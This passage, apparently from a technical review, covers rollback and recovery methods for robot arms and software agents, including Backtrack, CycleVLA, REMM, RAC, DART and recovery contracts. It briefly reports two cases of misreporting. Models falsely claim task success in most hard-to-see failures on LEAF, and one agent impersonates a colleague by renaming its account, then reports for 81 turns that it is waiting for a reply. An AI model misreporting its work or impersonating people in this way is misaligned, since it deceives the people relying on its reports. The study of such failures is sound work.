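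To train the predictor, Landeg and Tambe ran each VLA thousands of times and labelled every moment of an episode with that episode's final outcome. SmolVLA, the smallest of the three, ran 20,000 episodes and failed in 3,464. Nobody had to demonstrate a recovery or mark when a mistake occurred, so the labels are crude. A perfect grasp counts as an example of failure if the arm drops the object later.

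During a task, Backtrack works as follows:

1. The predictor gives a new estimate each time the VLA produces a batch of movements.
2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, set between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the model, a controller ignores the VLA and moves the arm backwards along its recent path.
3. The arm retreats for a fixed number of steps, or until the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold.
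4. The VLA takes over again and works from what the cameras now show. After three retreats in one episode, it continues without help.

### Why moved objects stay moved

The controller stores how the arm actually moved, which can differ from what the VLA commanded. If the VLA commands ten downward steps of 1 cm but the table stops the arm after 6 cm, reversing the stored movement returns the arm to its starting height, whereas reversing the commands would raise it 4 cm too far, perhaps into a shelf.

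The return is still approximate because the arm doesn't follow the reversed movements exactly either. If it fell short by 2% over a 50 cm retreat, it would end up 1 cm from its starting point. That error often won't matter, because a VLA receives a new image of the scene before it moves the arm again.

An error in position matters more if the arm is holding something. In the main tests, the controller also replayed the gripper's commands in reverse order, so the fingers reopened if the arm retreated past the point where it had grasped an object. An arm that had picked up the pan of boiling water would carry it back to the hob and release it roughly where it had been picked up. An error of 1 cm is harmless in the middle of the hob but could tip the pan at the edge.

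Objects that the arm isn't holding stay where the mistake left them, and the returning arm may hit them again. The benchmark *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) tests failures that leave both an object displaced and the gripper in the wrong state. Backtrack can correct only the arm and gripper. Landeg and Tambe point out that putting a displaced object back is a separate manipulation task.

In one episode from *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a model called K3 knocked over a bottle it was supposed to pour from. It tried repeatedly to grasp the bottle with the left arm, then switched to the right arm. The arms kept reaching new positions, but the bottle was still on its side when time ran out.

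Landeg and Tambe also measured the effect of an imperfect return. On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, they compared retracing the path with placing the arm instantly in its earlier position, which only a simulator can do. Retracing raised SmolVLA's success rate by 2.8 points, and the instant return raised it by 5.7. The instant return is more exact and takes no time, so the experiment doesn't show which advantage made the difference.

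### Results on long tasks

The main results come from LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several steps each:

| Model | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48.2% |

Each success rate is based on 2,500 episodes. The models without Backtrack had the same doubled time limit, and retreats counted against it, so the comparison is fair with respect to time. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five groups of episodes. On the other two groups, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up, but the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 points to 0.7.

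In tests, all of them run in simulation, returning the arm and trying again rescued a useful share of failures without any change to the VLA. The tests don't show how accurately a physical arm would retrace its path or what it would hit on the way.

On three sets of shorter tasks, most gains were much smaller, and success fell slightly in three of the nine combinations of model and task set.

### When going back costs more than it saves

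A retreat can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded, by using up time or by letting go of an object that the arm was holding correctly. Landeg and Tambe express the trade-off with a simple formula:

change in success rate = *cF* − *bS*

*F* and *S* are the shares of attempts that fail and succeed without Backtrack. *c* is the share of failures that it rescues, and *b* is the share of successes that it disrupts. Suppose it rescues 25% of failures and disrupts 4% of successes:

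| Success rate without Backtrack | Rescued per 100 attempts | Disrupted per 100 attempts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 9.8 | 2.4 | +7.3 points |
| 86.2% | 3.4 | 3.4 | None |
| 99.2% | 0.2 | 4.0 | −3.8 points |

The break-even success rate is *c* / (*b* + *c*). Above it, too few failures remain to make up for the disrupted successes.

The values of *b* and *c* in this example are invented, but 99.2% is the real success rate of π0.5 on one set of short tasks. Backtrack raised that rate by 0.16 points, or four episodes in 2,500. Only 20 episodes had failed without Backtrack, so even if it rescued all 20, it disrupted at most 16 of the 2,480 successes, or 0.6%.

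A recovery rule that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, so the manufacturer should repeat the comparison after every update to the VLA. It will have to retrain the predictor anyway, because the predictor takes the model's internal features as input.

The number of disrupted successes depends partly on false alarms. In a check on recorded π0.5 episodes, a threshold of 0.99 caught 80% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 caught 96% but raised the false-alarm rate to 6.1%. On the long tasks, π0.5 did 1.9 points worse than without help when the lower threshold was combined with retreats of up to 150 steps, but 0.8 points better with retreats of 50 steps. A short retreat probably wastes less time when the alarm is false.

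False alarms can be common without doing much harm. With π0-FAST, Backtrack intervened in 33.7% of the long episodes, although only 14.7% failed without it. More than half of the interrupted episodes would probably have succeeded anyway, yet the success rate rose by seven percentage points.

### Returning to the start of a subtask

Backtrack moves the arm back along its path regardless of what the arm was doing. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead returns the arm to the start of an earlier subtask, such as grasping a grape. It splits the training demonstrations into subtasks and trains the VLA to output two extra numbers, one for progress through the current subtask and one to signal its end.

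When progress on a subtask reaches 90%, a separate vision-language model, GPT-5.2, uses images from two cameras to decide whether the arm should continue or go back, and to which subtask it should return. If the arm has dropped a grape on the way to the plate, for example, repeating the last movement won't help, so the arm returns to the start of the grasp. Checking before the subtask ends can also catch some mistakes in time to correct them, such as a misaligned peg that hasn't jammed yet.

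CycleVLA reverses the recorded movements much as Backtrack does. It doesn't restore the objects either, so the VLA has to find the grape wherever it now is. For the retry, the VLA generates eight possible movement sequences, and the system picks the one with the smallest average distance from the others. This relies on the tendency of a model trained on successful demonstrations to produce similar movements when it is doing the task correctly.

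In simulation, one version of CycleVLA succeeded in 89.3% of episodes without correction. Going back and retrying with a randomly chosen sequence raised this to 92.5%. Retrying with the most typical of eight sequences instead raised it to 95.3%, so the better choice of sequence added almost as much as going back and retrying did.

Ma and colleagues also tried ending runs as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure, and counted those runs as failures. The success rate fell to 79.7%, almost ten points below the rate without any correction, so about one run in ten would have succeeded if a false alarm had not ended it. A predictor this unreliable is a poor basis for aborting a run, though it is good enough to trigger a retreat if the retreat itself is harmless.

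CycleVLA has also run on a physical arm, which hung a teapot on a mug holder, put fruit on plates and packed groceries into cookware. It succeeded in 41 of 45 trials, compared with 36 of 45 for the same VLA without correction, a difference that chance could explain. In a harder test, a person moved the target, swapped it for something else or added a lookalike just before the check, and the arm recovered in about 80% of trials. When the person moved the mug holder while the arm was hanging the teapot on it, success fell to 67%.

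The method assumes that the robot can reverse its movements, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in irreversible settings. For example, an arm can take a teapot back off a peg by reversing its movements, but it can't return poured tea to the pot that way.

### How to undo a push

When an arm pushes a cube across a table and then retracts, the cube stays where it was pushed because the arm isn't holding it. As with compensation in software agents, returning the cube takes a different action, such as picking it up and carrying it back.

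Yildirim, Rauso and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning*, built a system that works out such an action. From a few demonstrations, it describes a skill by the conditions that must hold beforehand (*Pre*), those that the skill makes true (*Add*) and those that it makes false (*Del*). The target for undoing the skill is then

*I* = *Pre* ∪ *Del* ∪ ¬*Add*

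Everything the skill needed or removed must be true again, and everything it added must be false. For the push, the cube must be back at its starting place and away from its destination, with the open gripper near the cube.

A planner searches for a sequence of ready-made actions that meets these conditions. In the experiment, it picked up the cube and put it down near its starting place, with an average error of 16.6 mm. A neural network then took over and reduced the average error to 1.4 mm. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Training rewarded the network for reducing the remaining error and penalized it for undoing a condition that the planner had already met.

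The cube ended within 1 cm of its starting place in nine of ten runs, compared with one of ten for the planner alone. Random movements after the planner's attempt succeeded in five of ten, so the test was fairly easy to pass. With only ten runs, the method's true success rate could be from about 55% to almost 100%. The researchers tested a single simulated task and wrote the conditions and the pick-and-place actions by hand.

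This is closer to a full rollback than anything Backtrack or CycleVLA does, because it restores the object. But it restores only what the conditions describe. If the object were a full cup of tea instead of a cube, the arm could spill the tea, put the cup back within 2 mm, and still meet every condition. Somebody has to list everything that matters about the earlier state, which is as hard as listing everything that counts as a failure in a kitchen.

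The robot can also return to an earlier goal without retracing its path. In *FastHarness*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra supervise a frozen VLA, π0.5, in simulation. After an error, the supervisor first guides a repair on the spot, such as grasping a dropped bottle again. If this fails, it chooses a stage that it verified earlier in the episode, and the VLA generates new movements towards that stage from the current scene. In one run, the third toy rabbit was about to fall outside a basket. The supervisor went back to the goal of having two rabbits in the basket, confirmed that both were still there and then dealt with the third.

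The system succeeded in 63 of 65 episodes across four tasks. One of the two failures came after 20 reviews in which the supervisor never started a recovery. The system was also slow, averaging 52 minutes per episode even after it had learned to request fewer reviews. In the two tasks that Lin and colleagues timed in detail, communicating with the supervisor took more than 80% of the time. Such delays may be acceptable for a robot folding clothes but not for one holding a heavy load.

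### Recovery without a written routine

Engineers may not need to write these routines if the models can recover by themselves. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026), a vision-language model keeps a short written record of what the robot has done and passes the VLA one subtask at a time. After a failed grasp, the VLA on its own could remain stuck until time ran out. With the record, the system noted that the gripper wasn't holding the object, instructed the VLA to reopen the gripper and tried again, even though nobody had programmed a recovery controller.

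With the record, a physical robot completed an average of 66.3% of stages over 20 trials, up from 62.5%. This corresponds to one extra successful grasp, 11 instead of 10, so it shows that the behaviour can arise but not that it is reliable. The gain was larger in a simulated package-sorting task, from 41.7% to 63.9%. In another simulation, the record helped the robot remember to press a radio's button before putting the radio down, but it didn't make the robot's movements more precise, and the press succeeded only 10% of the time.

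Stronger evidence comes from *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that turns only anticlockwise or a box with a transparent lid. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, completed 50% of the test runs on its first attempt. In 87% of those successes, it made and corrected an error along the way. Within three attempts, it completed 86.7%.

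On tasks where the simulator reset the scene between attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached 86% with a memory of its earlier attempts and 62% without one. Backtrack has no such memory and sends an unchanged VLA back to try again. However, the simulator's resets are themselves a rollback, and in a home a person would have to put everything back.

VLAs did much worse. Even after training on successful runs, none of the four specialised robot models that Xie and colleagues tested completed more than 16.1% of its runs on the first attempt. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which examined recovery on a small arm, π0.5 recovered from 31% of its intermediate failures without help, and SmolVLA from only 3%.

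As with software agents, rolling back a robot arm doesn't correct a bad plan, so a retry often repeats the mistake. In *RoboARCade* (2026), another benchmark for models that control robots, 38% to 76% of attempts that failed because of a wrong approach were followed by another wrong approach, depending on the model.

The best models also have trouble with steps they undo by accident, for example when they knock a block off its mark while closing a lid. GPT-6 Astra accidentally undid a step in about half of its attempts at tasks where Xie and colleagues tracked individual steps. Across the models, the arm restored all the lost progress in at most a third of such cases. The models seldom rechecked a step after marking it as done.

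Models also reported success in 85% of failed attempts on two tasks where failures were hard to see. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, mistook the box's transparent lid for its floor and reported that the cubes were in place. A robot's own report that it has recovered is therefore weak evidence for letting it restart.

Written rules and learned recovery can support each other. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1-Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements before doing anything irreversible, and to recheck earlier steps after finishing each new one. With these rules, it restored steps that had come undone in 60% of cases, up from 25%, and false claims of completion fell from 22% to 14%.

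### REMM's 51 physical trials

Xie and colleagues' models rarely detected that a finished step had come undone. *REMM* (Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a memory that records why the robot counts a step as finished.

Suppose the robot has to deliver an orange block in a bowl. The memory records that the block is in the bowl and that the bowl is at its destination, which together support the conclusion that the robot has delivered the block. If a person takes the block out, REMM withdraws that conclusion but keeps the bowl's location, because nothing has happened to the bowl. It then schedules an instruction to fetch the block. REMM accepts a visual change only after two observations agree, to avoid reacting to a single bad image. It doesn't count a block as moved just because the block has disappeared from view.

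The researchers ran 51 trials on a physical robot. All three systems used the same frozen VLA, and one of them added an adapted version of HiMe, an earlier memory system:

| System | Trials | Fully completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 18 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| VLA with adapted HiMe | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| VLA with REMM | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

In the tasks where a person disturbed the scene during transport, REMM completed 91% of the work on average, compared with 57% for the better of the other two systems. This is good evidence that a robot can repair its work after such a disturbance without retraining its VLA.

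The operator helped in at least four of REMM's 17 trials, including two of the ten full completions. In one of these, the operator nudged a block. Three other trials have no record of whether anyone helped. Even if the operator had never helped, 17 trials with no complete failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

REMM's recovery is also only partly learned, because the VLA learned the movements but people supplied the links between facts and conclusions. REMM starts a repair only when the current skill has ended and the arm is still, and it can't interrupt an unsafe movement. A robot with REMM therefore needs a separate safe stop.

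### Harm that success rates leave out

These experiments mostly measure how much of a task the robot completes, but a robot can complete a task and still break something. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added a damage score to two robot simulators. GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes but did so without damage in only 4%. In a small test on a physical arm, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

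Neither study tested rollback, but Backtrack's predictor has the same limitation because it learns only from whether each episode succeeded or failed. If the arm chips a cup and then finishes the task, the whole episode counts as a success.

The formula for net benefit also leaves out harm. On the long tasks, Backtrack interrupted SmolVLA in 42.6% of episodes and raised its success rate by 7.4 percentage points. If a retreat knocked something over in one of every hundred interrupted episodes, there would be one accident for about every 17 extra successes. That would be acceptable if the arm were moving wooden blocks, but not if it were carrying boiling water. Landeg and Tambe counted only completed tasks, so the real accident rate is unknown.

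Training can reduce harm if someone measures it. Balaji and colleagues removed damaging demonstrations from a policy's training data and tested the result on a physical arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of trials to 15%, while task completion stayed about the same. Fewer unsafe actions leave less to recover from, but 15% is still far too high for a robot that pours water near electronics.

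### Steps with no way back

Recovery also has to start in time. In one case from *RESETTLE* (2026), a study of corrective control for robot arms, a bowl hit a drawer and fell. The recovery started only after the arm had moved on, and the robot didn't get the bowl back. Backtrack also can't recover from a failure that has made the task physically impossible. CycleVLA checks at 90% of a subtask, which is early enough to correct a badly aligned grasp but far too late to correct a pour.

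None of these methods includes a general way to find the point of no return. An engineer could specify that point for each skill and have the controller delete the stored path when the arm passes it. After that, a high failure estimate would trigger the prepared safe stop instead of a retreat. The engineer could also forbid any retreat that reopens the gripper unless the robot has confirmed that something is supporting the load.

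When the arm retreats, a person's hand may be in the space it left two seconds ago. The limits on speed and separation distance must therefore apply to a retreat as to any other movement, and a protective stop must be able to interrupt it.

The largest gap in these methods is their lack of guarantees. A backup controller has a recoverable set, but these methods have only an average success rate on the tested tasks, which can change a great deal from one set of tasks to another. Backtrack cut π0-FAST's failures by almost half on the long tasks but slightly increased them on two of the sets of short tasks.

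Learned recovery is therefore best suited to failures where a failed attempt wastes only time, such as a missed grasp of a wooden block. *Recova* (2026) describes a sensible approach to these. Its robot tries a learned or programmed recovery, checks that the scene is workable again, and asks a person for help if nothing succeeds.

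## Written recovery contracts for AI-assembled plans

Learned recovery fixes many small mistakes but can't guarantee that it will fix any particular one. Engineers can instead write a recovery contract for each robot skill, which states in software-readable form how the skill can fail and what the robot does if it fails. Because each skill has its own contract, each step of a plan has recovery instructions even when an AI planner combines skills in a new order. But the instructions for separate steps may not work together.

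### Sagas

The idea of giving every step its own undo comes from databases, where a transaction that runs for hours can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions that each take effect immediately. Each short transaction has a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

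With steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and compensations *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, a saga ends in one of two ways:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₁

Either every step succeeds, or step *k* + 1 fails and the system compensates for the previous *k* steps in reverse order. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. A robot that has opened a cupboard and taken out a pan has to put the pan back before it closes the door.

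Unlike an atomic transaction, a saga lets other people see its intermediate results. A traveller may find a hotel full because of a booking that a saga cancels a minute later.

### Undoing an AI agent's actions

An AI agent may choose each step only after it has the result of the last one, so a programmer can't write the undo sequence in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, build the sequence from a record of what the agent did. Their software intercepts every call that the agent makes to an outside tool, such as a booking system, and writes it to a log. When a call fails, RAC responds as follows:

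1. If the error looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
2. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If there is none, RAC goes back through the log and compensates for every completed call, latest first.
4. It gives the agent a report of what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

To cancel a flight, RAC must identify the tool that reverses "book flight" and the booking reference to pass to it. The developer or the tool's maker can specify this. Otherwise a language model works it out, as in most of the experiments.

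On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline, 100% of retail and 99% of telecom cases. Without RAC, the same agent succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the steps and their compensations beforehand, did about as well as RAC, with 97%, 98% and 100%. But a run also counts as a success if the agent hands the request to a human and leaves no side effects. In the telecom cases, RAC completed the task in 99% of runs and SagaLLM in only 2%.

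On five harder planning tasks, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 52,000 to 250,000 for SagaLLM. The plain agent completed all 15 of its runs on these tasks, so the results don't show that it needed RAC.

### When a possible rollback is not a valid one

Suppose an AI assistant looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can restore the assistant to its state before the lookup, but the invitations have already gone out, and when the assistant proposes times again, the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

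Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, use this example to separate rollbacks that software can perform from those that leave a consistent result. Their system, DART, accepts a restore point only if it passes four tests:

- The software can tell exactly which subtask failed.
- The subtask had finished a stage at that point and had everything it needed to hand over.
- Starting again from there repeats only work within the failed subtask.
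- The rules on side effects allow a rollback past that point.

DART then checks whether another finished subtask has used the failed one's output. If so, as with the invitations, it blocks the rollback and runs the whole task again.

In one scheduling test, restoring a checkpoint with the agent framework LangGraph failed every time. Rerunning the whole task succeeded but repeated a median of 25.5 actions, whereas DART repeated one. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks, all of them safe, and blocked 12 that did need blocking. With only 35 cases, the true share of unsafe rollbacks could still be as high as 8%. People had also reviewed the possible restore points and the rules on side effects before the tests.

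The same problem arises in a factory. Suppose one arm places a base plate in a fixture and a second arm bolts a bracket to it. The first arm then detects that it picked up the wrong plate. It can still reach the plate, but pulling the plate out could damage the bracket. DART's check would rightly block this rollback. But its fallback wouldn't work, because the arms can't run the task again until somebody has unbolted the bracket and cleared the fixture.

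### Three assumptions that fail for a robot

RAC and DART were built for software agents, and they assume a complete log, an available way to undo each step and a world that stays much as the agent left it. Chen and colleagues list partial observability, irreversibility and unverifiable outcomes among the constraints that set robots apart from software agents. Each of these constraints weakens at least one of those assumptions.

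A robot's log may record that the robot grasped a pan, lifted it and drove to the sink. The log omits the water the robot spilled and the chair it pushed aside on the way, because neither was a commanded action. Reversing every logged step would leave the floor wet and the chair in the wrong place.

A missing inverse is more dangerous. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because the alternative would interfere with ordinary operations. Printing a line of text on a screen can't be undone, for example, and RAC shouldn't raise an error over it. But pouring water out of a pan can't be undone either. Under this rule, a robot reversing its steps would skip the pour, put the empty pan back on the hob and report a complete rollback. A planner that relied on the report might then turn on the hob. A robot should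 instead treat any skill that has no declared compensation as irreversible by default.

An inverse can also fail when the robot tries it, since physical rollback is only approximate. RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. In a travel booking, this leaves a hotel room that someone has to cancel by hand, but a robot could be left holding the pan in mid-air. The robot therefore needs a safe stop for every point in the reversal as well as in the plan.

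A robot's surroundings can change while it works. An airline will usually still accept a cancellation an hour after the booking, but a robot returning a pan to the hob may find another pot there. Just before starting each compensating action, the robot has to check that the conditions for it still hold, and it needs a second option if they don't.

### What a contract for a grasp contains

In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write contracts for robot skills that different developers publish separately. They call such a skill an embodied capability module (ECM). Each contract covers the skill's inputs and outputs, the conditions under which it works, the hardware and computing power it needs, its permissions, its recovery behaviour and its version.

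Their example for a basic grasp can be compared with the seven parts of a complete recovery requirement:

| Part | Grasp entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A slip (classed as transient) or a collision (classed as critical) |
| Detector | Not named, though the skill requires a wrist camera and a force sensor |
| Time allowed | Five seconds for the skill, no limit for the recovery |
| Response | Up to three retries, each with a new grasp pose |
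| Final state | The pose before the grasp |
| Restart | Not stated |
| If the response fails | A human takes over after three failures |

This is far more than a robot skill normally declares, and a planner can read it before choosing the skill. But it is unclear whether the first attempt counts as a failure. If it does, the human takes over after two retries and the third never happens. The entry also doesn't limit retries to slips, so it may allow the arm to try again straight after a collision.

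"The pose before the grasp" describes only the arm, so if the object slips after the lift, the arm can return to that pose while the object lies on the floor. The entry also doesn't specify what the gripper does while the robot waits for the human.

Qin and colleagues provide a field for a safe stop. This entry leaves it out, but two longer examples fill it in. In one, a navigation skill brakes and holds its position. In the other, a precision grasp freezes the arm, relaxes its grip to a safe force and pulls back if it isn't holding anything. Each stop is sensible for its skill alone, but if the robot is carrying the pan of boiling water, the navigation skill must brake at no more than about 1.2 m/s², and its contract has no field for what the arm is holding. A planner that combines the two skills would have to pass that limit from one to the other.

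Writing a contract doesn't take long. A team member who had not worked on the checker wrote one for the precision grasp in 24 minutes and spent four of those minutes on the recovery part. This was only one session, and the writer knew the field. Four minutes is enough to fill in the recovery part, but probably not to find out what happens to a fragile object when the hand relaxes its grip.

### When two contracts conflict

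Qin and colleagues describe a hospital robot that drives to a shelf, grasps a medical instrument and hands it to a clinician. If the grasp fails, the grasp skill tries again with more force, but the navigation skill's designers assumed that the robot would retreat to a safe waypoint after a failure. Either response may be reasonable alone, but if the base starts to retreat while the hand is tightening its grip, the robot could pull the instrument off the shelf or drag the shelf along.

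Their framework therefore compares the recovery fields of neighbouring skills. The robot must be able to reach the rollback states, a retry must not break a condition that another skill relies on, and the rules for calling in a human must be consistent. In the hospital example, the contracts could give the grasp skill control until it has used up its retries, and only then let the base move.

Checking only neighbouring skills isn't enough for a rollback through the whole plan. A plan with ten skills has nine neighbouring pairs but 45 pairs in total. For example, the ninth skill's recovery may need the space where the second skill put a tray. Qin and colleagues also check the whole chain for such conflicts, including two skills that need the same gripper.

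An update can introduce a conflict that ordinary software checks miss. In another of their examples, a new version of the grasp skill takes the same inputs, but after a failure it tries a different pose instead of more force. The framework marks this as a change in recovery behaviour, so every combination that uses the skill needs checking again. An engineer can do this for a fixed set of programs, but an AI planner's combinations don't exist until it produces a plan, so the check has to run on each new plan.

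### What the checker predicted

Qin and colleagues tested the contracts on bugs that other developers had documented in software built on ROS. They reconstructed contracts from the published interfaces of the modules involved and ran a checker whose rules they had fixed beforehand. A prediction counted only if the checker also identified the right kind of fault.

| | Older ROS 1 bugs | ROS 2 bugs |
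|---|---|---|
| Bugs tested | 32 | 16 |
| Predicted by the contract checker | 10 (31%) | 10 (62%) |
| Predicted by the best existing check | 2 (6%) | 3 (19%) |
| Recovery bugs predicted | None in the collection | 0 of 2 |

The checker did clearly better than existing tools, mainly because it found interface parts that had been renamed or removed, and skills that needed the same hardware. It raised no false alarms on 16 artificially corrected combinations, but it wrongly rejected one of six real repaired versions.

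The researchers knew about the bugs when they reconstructed the contracts, which could have made the predictions too easy. To check this, they had an AI agent reconstruct the relevant fields without telling it what had gone wrong. This led to three corrections and lowered the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%, but confirmed the remaining 20 predictions.

The recovery fields predicted neither of the two bugs. Two cases are too few to measure a success rate, since even a checker that caught three-quarters of such bugs would miss two in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers explain that their checker compares what the contracts declare, while conflicts between retries and rollbacks appear only when the skills run.

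They justify the recovery fields with safety standards instead: ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. These standards are a good reason to decide on stops and fallbacks in advance, but they don't show that comparing two recovery fields will reveal a conflict.

The hardware fields may currently be more useful for recovery. In a simulation, Qin and colleagues had two programs send speed commands to the same wheeled robot. The robot advanced 37 to 77 cm in four seconds when one program controlled it, but only 2 to 8 cm when both did, and it also turned by up to 86 degrees, a result neither program was designed to produce. The same could happen if an AI planner kept sending commands while a recovery routine tried to back the robot away. A contract can prevent this by declaring that only one program at a time may control the wheels, as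 long as the recovery routine can take control from the planner.

### Checking a plan before the robot starts

Contracts describe the skills, but the plan that combines them can also be unsafe. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, express safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Two of their rules for a kitchen robot are:

G(OvenOn → F OvenOff)

G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper))

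G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first rule requires the robot to turn the oven off at some point after it has been on, and the second forbids kitchen paper near the oven while it is on. Software can verify the first from the plan alone by looking for the step that turns the oven off. The second depends on where objects are, which a list of steps doesn't show. SENTINEL therefore also simulates several ways of carrying out the plan, combines them into a tree and checks the rules on every branch.

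Checking a plan before the robot moves is valuable because a rejected plan then leaves nothing to undo. *SLoSa* (2026), which covers small language models for robot planning, uses this approach in its experiment with a desktop robot arm. A verifier returns each rejected plan to the planner with an explanation, and the arm carries out only the plans that pass.

A rule about the order of steps can also make an abort easier. In one simulated task in *SLoSa*, the robot has to open a refrigerator before picking up the salmon that goes inside. If the door is stuck, the robot isn't holding the salmon yet and doesn't have to find somewhere to put it.

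A plan can satisfy all these rules and still have no recovery. Suppose a plan turns on the oven, puts in a dish, waits and turns the oven off. This satisfies the first oven rule, but if someone cancels the job during the wait, the robot never reaches the last step and the oven stays on.

To cover recovery, the software would have to check the plan as cut short at each step, followed by the recovery for that step. For a plan *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, this means that each sequence

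*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, *r*ₖ

must satisfy the rules, where *r*ₖ is the recovery after step *k*. A plan with ten steps and three kinds of failure per step has 30 such sequences in addition to the intended one. Checking 30 lists of steps is quick, but simulating them takes longer, and a simulated tree covers an interruption only if someone includes it.

The rules also need deadlines. If the robot recovers by calling a person who arrives an hour later and turns off the oven, the first rule still holds, because it only requires the oven to be off "eventually". Zhan and colleagues allow for timed rules, such as one requiring the robot to turn off a stove within ten minutes.

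Robots need a way to recover during a task even when their plans are checked beforehand. Liu, Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neuro–Symbolic Planning and Commissioning*, removed parts of an industrial planning system one at a time and found that it needed both its plan verification and its recovery skills. This makes sense because a verifier can reject a bad plan, but even a good plan can fail when a part slips.

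### Failures that nobody listed

The grasp entry lists a slip and a collision, but not a torn glove on the gripper, a cup glued to the table or a child grabbing the other end of the object. Nobody can list every failure, but the usual reply is that the contract can include a default response for any it doesn't name.

Perera and colleagues tested this idea with software agents. They added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the first, a machine failed temporarily, and in the second, permanently. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with a fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

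| System | Temporary failure | Permanent failure | Failed group booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with instructions on how to recover | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RAC | 3 | 3 | 2 |

By default, RAC retries, then looks for an alternative, then undoes everything. This worked in eight of nine runs, although nobody had listed the failures in advance. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC succeeded in six of nine runs, and so did the agent with recovery instructions. All the systems failed every run of the group booking. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a fixed default helps a weak model more than a strong one.

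A default also needs a limit. RAC averaged 15 compensations per run in the group booking, which needed only two cancellations. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits in the permanent failure case, it carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A booking system can tolerate the extra compensations, but for a robot each one is a movement that can go wrong.

The default is also harder to choose for a robot because undoing everything is often impossible and stopping can cause harm, as it did when robotaxis froze in traffic. It has to depend on the robot's state. While the robot is carrying the pan of boiling water, a reasonable default is to set it on the nearest free heatproof surface and call a person. Here is how that would work for four failures that a contract might not list:

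| Unlisted failure | Result of the default |
|---|---|
| The planner misunderstood the instruction | The pan ends up somewhere safe |
| A cat jumps onto the worktop | The robot uses another surface, if it detects the cat |
| The pan's handle works loose | Carrying the pan farther makes a spill more likely |
| Steam fogs the camera | The robot can't find a free surface |

The default works in the first two cases because the failure leaves everything the default needs intact. It doesn't work in the last two because the failure takes away the firm grip or clear view that the default depends on. So the reply is right for some unlisted failures, and an engineer can work out which ones.

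A recovery contract can list what the default needs, even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Here the robot needs a firm grip, working wheels, a view of a free surface and enough charge. It can monitor all four without knowing why one has failed. Each needs its own fallback for when it fails, much as the PX4 autopilot moves on to another response when the first isn't available. If the grip weakens, the robot stays where it is and lowers the pan to the floor. If the camera fogs, it stands still, holds the pan level and sounds an alarm.

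If the grip weakens while the camera is fogged, the robot has to lower boiling water to a floor it can't see. No entry in a contract makes that safe. The manufacturer can only make the two failures less likely to happen together, for example by adding a second camera away from the steam, or forbid the robot to carry boiling water.

A default also does nothing until something triggers it. DART handles only failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout, and many failures produce none. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of them, and none of the responses removed the error. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. A log and a list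 of compensations would not have helped, because there was no failed step to respond to.

For a robot, the contract already contains part of the remedy. The grasp entry states the skill's intended result, that the gripper is holding the object. If the robot measures the result after each grasp and it is wrong, the robot can start the default without identifying the cause. Some results are easier to measure than others. A force sensor in the hand can confirm that the robot is holding a pan, but confirming that no water has reached the floor requires a camera pointed at the floor.

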